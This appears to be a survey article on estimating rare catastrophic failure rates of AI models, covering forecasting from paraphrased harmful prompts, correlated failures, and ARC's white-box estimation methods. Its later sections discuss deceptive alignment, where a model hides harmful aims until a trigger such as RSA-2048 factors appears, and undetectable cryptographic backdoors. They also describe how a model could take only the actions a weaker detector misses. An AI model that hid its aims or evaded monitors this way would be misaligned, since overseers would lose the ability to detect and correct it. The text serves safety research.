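Angell and colleagues forecast the risk of new prompts without assuming any shape for the tail. Let F(τ) be the share of test prompts whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ. If the new prompts come from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of n has a probability above τ is about

1 − F(τ)^n.

Another model, Grok-3, wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. Predictions from a test set containing 30% of these 7,725 prompts were close to the actual worst case among the rest at a range of thresholds.

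This forecast was easy because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. Almost every request also had at least one paraphrase in the test set, so the unseen prompts were mostly new wordings of familiar requests. The formula also can't extrapolate beyond the test set. If τ is higher than every probability in the test set, F(τ) is 1 and the predicted risk is zero.

The paraphrases also show how much wording can matter. The probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one request for ways to spread xenophobia was about one in a million, but for one of the request's 25 paraphrases it was 19%. For each of 100 sampled requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers to the original and 100 to its most dangerous paraphrase. Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the originals and 31% of the paraphrases. Grok-3's paraphrases weren't designed to get round Phi-4's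 refusals, whereas an attacker's would be.

If users send different prompts from the ones in the test, the forecast describes the wrong population, however straight the tail is. We can correct for this if we know how large the change could be. If no kind of prompt is more than c times as common in use as in the test, the share of prompts above any given score is at most c times as large. In the worked example, with c = 100, the worst of 100,000 prompts could be as dangerous as the worst of ten million from the original population, which raises the forecast from 0.37 to 0.87. But if people start sending a kind of prompt that never occurred in the test population, no such c exists and we can't make the correction.

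Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts under distribution shift. They suggest using past traffic or a small public trial as the test set, and updating the forecast during deployment. Updating would help with gradual changes, since the highest scores would start to rise before the worst failures occurred, but it would give little warning of a jailbreak that appears suddenly and works every time.

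### Copies of one model fail together

The forecasts above also assume that prompts arrive independently. Suppose 1,000 patients with the same unusual condition each consult a different doctor, and each doctor gives dangerous advice on a different, randomly chosen 1% of conditions. About ten patients get dangerous advice, and the chance that none does is about 4 in 100,000, as for the 1,000 independent trials earlier. If the patients instead consult 1,000 copies of one model that always gives dangerous advice on the same 1% of conditions, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that nobody gets dangerous advice and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

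In general, if each of n requests fails with probability p, the expected number of failures is np whether or not they are related. If the outcomes of any two requests have correlation ρ, the variance of the number of failures is

np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ].

When ρ is zero, the relative variance falls as 1/n, as it does for coin tosses. When ρ is positive, the relative variance approaches ρ(1−p)/p rather than zero as the number of requests grows, so the failure rate is not self-averaging.

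Even a very small correlation between failures can matter. Suppose a model answers a million requests a day and fails once a day on average. If the failures are independent, 37% of days have none, and a day with ten or more happens about once in 25,000 years. Now suppose all the failures come from one unusual request, which 1,000 people send on the same day about once every 1,000 days, perhaps because a software update gives them all the same error message. The average is still one failure a day, but about 99.9% of days have none and the rest have 1,000. The correlation between failures on two requests from the same day is only about 0.001.

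A good safety record also becomes weaker evidence. If failures were independent and averaged one a day, 300 days without any would be practically impossible. When the failures come from the unusual request instead, there is a 74% chance of 300 days without any. The company has had only 300 chances to see that request arrive, even though it has handled 300 million requests without a failure.

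## Can a failure rate be computed from a network's internals?

A record of past requests does not include triggers that nobody has sent yet, but the model's weights already contain whatever makes it respond to them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use the weights to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without finding any input that causes one.

ARC explains the problem with a toy case. An AI assistant M suggests an action M(x) for each engineering project x, and it must never suggest anything like a doomsday device. A catastrophe detector C outputs 1 if an action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. The goal is to estimate

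P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from a distribution D.

ARC assumes that developers can use C during training, but that running it on every action afterwards would take too many resources. D could come from a red team, people who search for inputs that make the model misbehave. Even if the team has never found such an input, its method has some probability of producing one, and ARC wants to know that probability.

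### Multiplying instead of sampling

Suppose the detector flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once, and each respect depends on a feature inside M that is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01^20, or 10^−40. Nobody could measure this by sampling, but a few thousand inputs are enough to measure how often each feature is active.

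Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a similar example with three conditions, each true for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent and the detector fires only when all three hold, it fires with probability 10^−18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes roughly 3 million samples, while sampling the catastrophe directly takes 10^18.

Both calculations rely heavily on independence. Suppose one project in a billion is an odd kind that activates all 20 features together. Each feature would still appear active 1% of the time, but the probability of a catastrophe would be at least 10^−9, which is 10^31 times the estimate. A usable method therefore has to find the shared causes inside the network. ARC imagines an algorithm calculating the probability from an explanation in a formal language, rather than people finding these causes by reading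 the network. The explanation might be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to understand.

### Following a distribution through the layers

The simplest method in ARC's proposal treats the model and the detector as one network and tracks a probability distribution through it. It starts with a multivariate normal distribution over inputs, described by a mean for each number and a covariance for each pair. At each layer, it calculates the mean and covariance of the output, then replaces the output's distribution with the normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance, which is the closest normal distribution in KL divergence. At the last layer, it calculates the probability that the detector outputs 1.

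A single ReLU neuron, which passes on only positive numbers, shows how a normal approximation can go wrong in the tail. If the neuron's input is a standard normal number, its output has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives a 25% chance of a negative output, which never happens. It also gives a chance of about 3.5 × 10^−10 that the output is above 4, when the true chance is 3.2 × 10^−5, about 90,000 times higher. The approximation improves when a later neuron adds up many such outputs, but more slowly in the tails than in the middle.

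ARC considers layer-by-layer modelling fundamentally flawed for two further reasons. One is that it keeps no record of how the network computed each number. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input and stores the answer, and the second layer recomputes it and checks whether the two answers agree. They always will, but if the function looks random, the method will treat the answers as independent coin tosses and estimate a 50% chance of agreement.

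The other reason is that the method's distribution causes problems whether or not it includes combinations of activations that no input could produce. If it does, a network that checks its own consistency will seem to have some chance of failing the check, although it never does. If it includes only possible combinations, the estimate is exact for some set of inputs, which can rule out a sensible estimate. Suppose a function is equally likely to equal 0 on all N inputs or to equal 1 on exactly one, and nobody can efficiently tell which. A sensible estimate of how often it equals 1 is 1/(2N), but a method restricted to possible activations has to give zero unless it finds the special input. ARC suggests working with summary numbers, such as averages and correlations, that need not come from any single distribution.

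### Recombining activations

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods of this kind on small language models with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model's next token would be a particular target. They drew the tokens of each prompt independently from one of eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish text. They used greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the prompts.

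The target tokens had probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each method had a budget of about 65,000 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually not produce a given target even once. Wu and Hilton took the reference values from 4.3 billion runs, in which the rarest targets would appear only about four times each.

Their main method for using the model's internals, quadratic logit decomposition, works as follows:

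1. Run the model on 65,000 random prompts and record the 512 activations from which it computes the scores of all possible next tokens.
2. Rescale these activations so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1.
3. Find the shortest vector of rescaled activations that would make the model choose the target, and note its direction.
4. Split each recorded vector into a part along this direction and a remainder.
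5. Combine every part with every remainder, and count the fraction of combinations that would make the model choose the target.

The last step turns 65,000 real vectors into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and a sorting trick avoids checking each one. The method gains most when both pieces contribute equally to the rare event. If the pieces are independent and normally distributed, and the target appears when their sum is very large, estimating the probability of a 10^−9 event takes about 32,000 samples. If the event depends on just one of the pieces, recombining them doesn't help, and the method needs about a billion samples, as ordinary sampling does.

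Wu and Hilton compared this with two forms of importance sampling, which search for prompts that produce the target and then correct the estimate for the search. The first samples tokens more often if they tend to raise the target's score, treating each position separately. The second changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. They also tried fitting a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

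They measured errors with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − log(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low.

| Method | Loss, 1 layer | Loss, 2 layers | Loss, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal fit to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
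| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess stands in for ordinary sampling, which would almost always return zero. Importance sampling did best at every size. Recombining activations beat the constant guess, but its advantage shrank as the models got deeper. More samples improved it only up to a point, which suggests that the main problem is the assumption of independence. Uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other. For example, a standard normal number is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square.

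Wu and Hilton remain interested in such methods because importance sampling works only if the search finds a prompt that causes the event. Their example is a model that scrambles its input into a 256-bit code using the SHA-256 hash function. Treating the output as random gives an estimate of 2^−256, or about 10^−77, for the probability of a particular code, even though nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.

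### The best method depends on the penalty

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to the same activations and test problems. They fitted a distribution with heavier tails than the normal to each rescaled activation, then drew a population of activation vectors from these distributions. For each vector, they computed a margin, which is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. Each stage of the splitting set a higher threshold for this margin, up to the point at which the model would choose the target. At each stage, small random steps moved the copied vectors apart while keeping them above the threshold and plausible under the fitted distributions.

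This avoids searching through prompts, but it requires an accurate fitted distribution. Splitting is at best unbiased for the distribution it samples from, which here still treats the rescaled activations as independent. When Parulekar and Liu tried normal tails instead of heavier ones, the loss was typically about five times higher. They traced some severe underestimates, mostly on hexadecimal prompts, to a poor fit in the tails.

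Whether splitting beat recombination depended on the loss used to score the errors. Under squared log error, which treats overestimates and underestimates alike, splitting did better on all three models. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalizes underestimates more, recombination did better because it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

The two measures can also rank methods in opposite orders in a simple made-up case. Suppose method A's estimates are ten times too high half the time and ten times too low otherwise, while method B's are always 20 times too high. A has the lower average squared error of the natural logarithm (5.3, against 9.0 for B), but B has the lower average Itakura–Saito loss (2.0, against 4.1 for A). Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably prefer B, because its estimates are never too low, but someone who had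 to investigate every alarm might prefer A.

Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses that makes this choice explicit. If the true probability is q and the estimate is p, the loss is

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p.

A larger α penalises underestimates more heavily. When ε is zero, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 gives the same penalty to estimates that are too high or too low by the same factor. A small positive ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, as it often was with importance sampling. Wu and Hilton had instead adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula before scoring them, but fitting it required the true probabilities, which a developer with a real model would not have. With α = 1.5 and no such adjustment, splitting scored better than all the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination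 on the two-layer model.

### Wide random networks

The strongest result so far for calculation from internals applies to untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The weights are independent normal numbers with variance 2/n, where n is the width of each layer, and the inputs are standard normal. The task is to calculate the average output over inputs for a fixed set of weights. This is a quenched average, whereas most theories of wide networks average over the weights.

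The algorithm describes the activations at each layer by their cumulants. The first cumulants are the means and the second are the covariances. Third and higher cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations are from being normally distributed. They tend to be small in a wide network. For example, if a neuron adds up n independent signals, each divided by √n, its third cumulant shrinks as 1/√n and its fourth as 1/n.

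The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input, where every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and everything else is zero. A matrix of weights changes cumulants by an exact formula. An activation function is harder, because it isn't linear. Wu and colleagues replace it with a Hermite expansion, a sum of polynomials chosen to fit best where a normal input is most likely to fall. For a ReLU neuron with a standard normal input z, the expansion begins

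0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) + …

The cumulants of the input then determine those of the output, at least approximately. The algorithm keeps cumulants up to some order K, discards the rest, and moves on to the next layer. The first cumulant after the last layer is the estimate.

Discarding terms is safe only if they are small. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so terms with higher powers of it soon become negligible. But a single neuron's variance doesn't shrink with width, and neither do its powers. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the cumulants for powers of a single neuron's output separately. They also keep one extra summary number when K is odd. When they removed these two corrections, the error stopped falling as the network got wider. With both corrections, the mean squared error falls as 1/n^K, so doubling the width divides it by about 2^K.

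The best version provably reaches a mean squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling, so at large widths it is faster by a factor of about n. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and an ε² that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n² but no faster than some power of 1/n.

In experiments at width 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, for the same number of arithmetic operations. With eight hidden layers and K = 4, they did worse than sampling. In theory, they would outperform it again if the network were wide enough, but real networks can be deep. According to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the current code also often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised it for the hardware.

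To study rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. They used networks with four hidden layers and kept cumulants up to the third order. The calculation took about as much computing as 5,695 random samples. For probabilities near 1.8 in a million, a hundredth of what that many samples can normally detect, its relative error was below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computing would have a relative error of about 1,000%, and would need around 6 million samples to reach 30%. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probability fell to around 2 × 10^−8, nearly 10,000 times smaller than 5,695 samples can normally detect.

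The algorithm uses typical-case theory to estimate the probability of rare events. Wide layers produce nearly normal activations for almost every draw of the weights, so the algorithm can ignore some details of a network. It calculates the rest from the actual weights, which gives each network its own estimate. A single typical value would have been almost useless, because the failure probabilities in the test spanned about seven orders of magnitude.

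### From random networks to trained ones

Training gives a network structure that random weights don't have, and specific high-order cumulants may then matter more than low-order ones. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a rule for updating the estimator after each step of training. Extra information, which ARC calls "advice", would specify which unusual cumulants to track and would change along with the weights.

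The advice might describe a more structured distribution from which the current weights look like a random draw. The estimator could then handle the structured part exactly and treat the rest as random. ARC admits this idea doesn't quite work as stated. For instance, a network might first scramble its own weights and then use the scrambled version, which might not have a simple description even if the original weights do.

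This plan is based on a conjecture that ARC calls the matching sampling principle. Under the conjecture, every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the size of the network, that lets an algorithm estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The algorithm has to work "mechanistically", by deduction from the network's structure. Suppose an algorithm runs a network on 100 of the 2^n possible inputs and gets an output of 1 each time. A sampling algorithm would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic one should answer 100/2^n if its explanation suggested an average of 0 and gave no reason to connect those inputs with the others. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so nobody can prove or refute the conjecture as it stands.

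If the principle were stated carelessly, an explanation could satisfy it just by containing the answer. ARC therefore requires the estimator to answer a range of randomly chosen questions about the network. A stronger version, called "train and explain", also requires an algorithm that finds the explanation during training, using an amount of compute comparable to the training itself. ARC would consider doubling the training compute a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

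Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for rare failures. With N samples, the squared error in estimating a probability p averages about p/N. An algorithm that always answers zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller than p/N whenever p is below 1/N, so it would match sampling on any failure that rare. ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling on every network would do much better on trained ones, because they have more structure to exploit. The random-network experiments show that such gains are possible, but they are not evidence that the gains will occur in trained networks.

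Progress on trained networks has been limited. In 2025, ARC reported a partial solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the output weights. Wu and colleagues also trained a small network to imitate a random one by reducing a calculated estimate of the error, without running any samples. This method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. If it scaled up, it might teach a model to avoid a disaster that had never occurred in training, because the calculated loss would include the disaster's probability.

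The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest in 2026, invited entrants to estimate the outputs of random networks. One entrant reported much larger errors from purely analytic methods than from a hybrid that also used sampling, which is consistent with the difficulty at large depths.

### A model that waits for its moment

A failure rate is hardest to estimate for a model that behaves well until some rare condition holds. ARC is particularly concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model with harmful aims behaves well in training so that it can act on them later. Such a model might pass every test if it could recognise when it was being tested.

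ARC argues that the model would still probably make mistakes. Suppose it mistakes a test for a real opportunity once in a trillion inputs. A tester would need about 3 trillion inputs for a 95% chance of seeing this happen. But a harmless model would be far less likely to produce the same output, because a catastrophic action is complicated and very unlikely to happen by accident. If the harmless model's probability were 10^−40, an estimate wrong by a factor of a million would still distinguish the two models. The same reasoning covers a model that doesn't try to recognise tests and takes such an action at random, rarely enough to survive training but often enough to do it eventually in use.

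The argument is much weaker if the condition leaves no room for mistakes. *Competing with sampling* mentions a model that acts catastrophically when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factorised. The model can check proposed factors by multiplying them, so it will never mistake wrong factors for right ones. A red team can't write the dangerous input and is unlikely to draw it from any distribution it can sample. ARC answers that D must be able to include inputs that nobody can produce. The estimator would need to assign some probability to the correct factors appearing, and then determine from the weights what the model would do.

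The choice of D matters even if the calculation is perfect. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret 256-bit code. If D draws codes at random, the correct failure probability is about 10^−77, far below the 10^−40 in ARC's first example. If someone who knows the code enters it, the failure probability is 1. ARC acknowledges this problem for a model that can predict a future opportunity its testers don't know about. ARC hopes to give the estimator the model's knowledge of future inputs, but doesn't yet have a method.

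### Can someone hide a trigger from every inspection?

A backdoor is a trigger that someone plants in a model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to build backdoors that no efficient test can find, given standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers.

One of their constructions adds to a model a check for a digital signature, a code that is easy to verify but infeasible to forge without a secret key. A person with the key can alter any input slightly so that it passes the check and changes the model's output. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the original and altered models differ, so testing fails to detect the change. Someone who can read the network might still notice the signature check.

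Another construction also defeats inspection of the weights. It applies to a simple learning method that begins by drawing random features, which a dishonest trainer draws from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern. Anyone who could efficiently tell the resulting model from an honest one, even with full access to the weights and the training data, could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof does not cover the large language models that companies deploy.

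The theorem implies that no efficient estimator can reliably give the backdoored model a higher probability of failure than the honest one from the weights alone. If one could, anyone could use it to tell the two models apart, which the theorem rules out. This limit applies to estimators based on cumulants or splitting, however much they are improved.

In its general reply to such computational barriers, ARC accepts that accurate estimates are infeasible for arbitrary functions, and illustrates the difficulty with logical formulas. Suppose a model acts catastrophically if its input satisfies a formula made up of many clauses, each satisfied by seven-eighths of random inputs. Working out what fraction of inputs satisfies all the clauses is generally infeasible. But for randomly chosen formulas, multiplying the clauses' probabilities gives the right answer on average. With 100 clauses, the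 estimate is (7/8)^100, or about 1.6 in a million. It may be wrong for a particular formula, but without more information there is no reason to revise it.

If training instead selected the formula because a particular input satisfies it, this estimate could be far too low. But training would then have used information about that input, which an estimator that followed the training could also use. ARC therefore hopes to match the information contained in the model or used by its training process, without having to solve every hard problem.

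For undetectable backdoors, this reply works only if there is an honest record of training. The dishonest trainer keeps the key and hands over only the finished model, whereas the "train and explain" version of ARC's principle gives the explaining algorithm every random choice made in training, which here would include the key. The theorem therefore rules out ARC's approach for a customer or regulator who receives only the weights from a supplier they don't trust, but not for a company that records its own training honestly. Even for that company, it is still a conjecture that an algorithm can always follow training well enough to find a trigger.

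### What if the detector is inadequate?

All these methods estimate how often the detector outputs 1, so they can't be better than the detector. ARC doesn't know how to build an adequate one. Its default proposal is to use a weaker AI system that developers trust and give it every advantage. The weaker system could take longer to think, question the stronger one about each part of its plan, run experiments, and flag anything it doesn't understand.

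This detector doesn't have to catch every catastrophe. If it recognises one harmful action in 1,000, a deceptive model's probability of being flagged falls from 10^−12 to 10^−15, still far above 10^−40. But if the detector can never recognise some harmful actions, and the model can identify them, the model can take only those. Its probability of being flagged would then be zero, and even an exact calculation of that probability would make a dangerous model look safe.

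False alarms are harder to handle here than in biased sampling, because a calculation that never finds an input gives people no flagged outputs to check. If a harmless model mistakenly sets off the detector on one input in a billion, false alarms at that rate will hide a deceptive model's errors at one in a trillion.

An action might look harmless because it is, or because the model designed it to fool the detector. ARC hopes to strengthen the detector by building an explanation of why it normally outputs 0 and flagging any input for which it outputs 0 for a different reason. This requires the same kind of explanation as the probability estimates, so it can't serve as a backup if nobody finds a way to produce such explanations for trained networks.

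Without an adequate detector, developers could still estimate the probability of events that a program can recognise, such as the coding assistant issuing a command to delete files. Wu and Hilton point out that such events can be complicated. For example, "the model writes buggy code" has a well-defined probability if it means that a second, fixed model answers yes when asked whether the code contains bugs, although the second model may miss some bugs.
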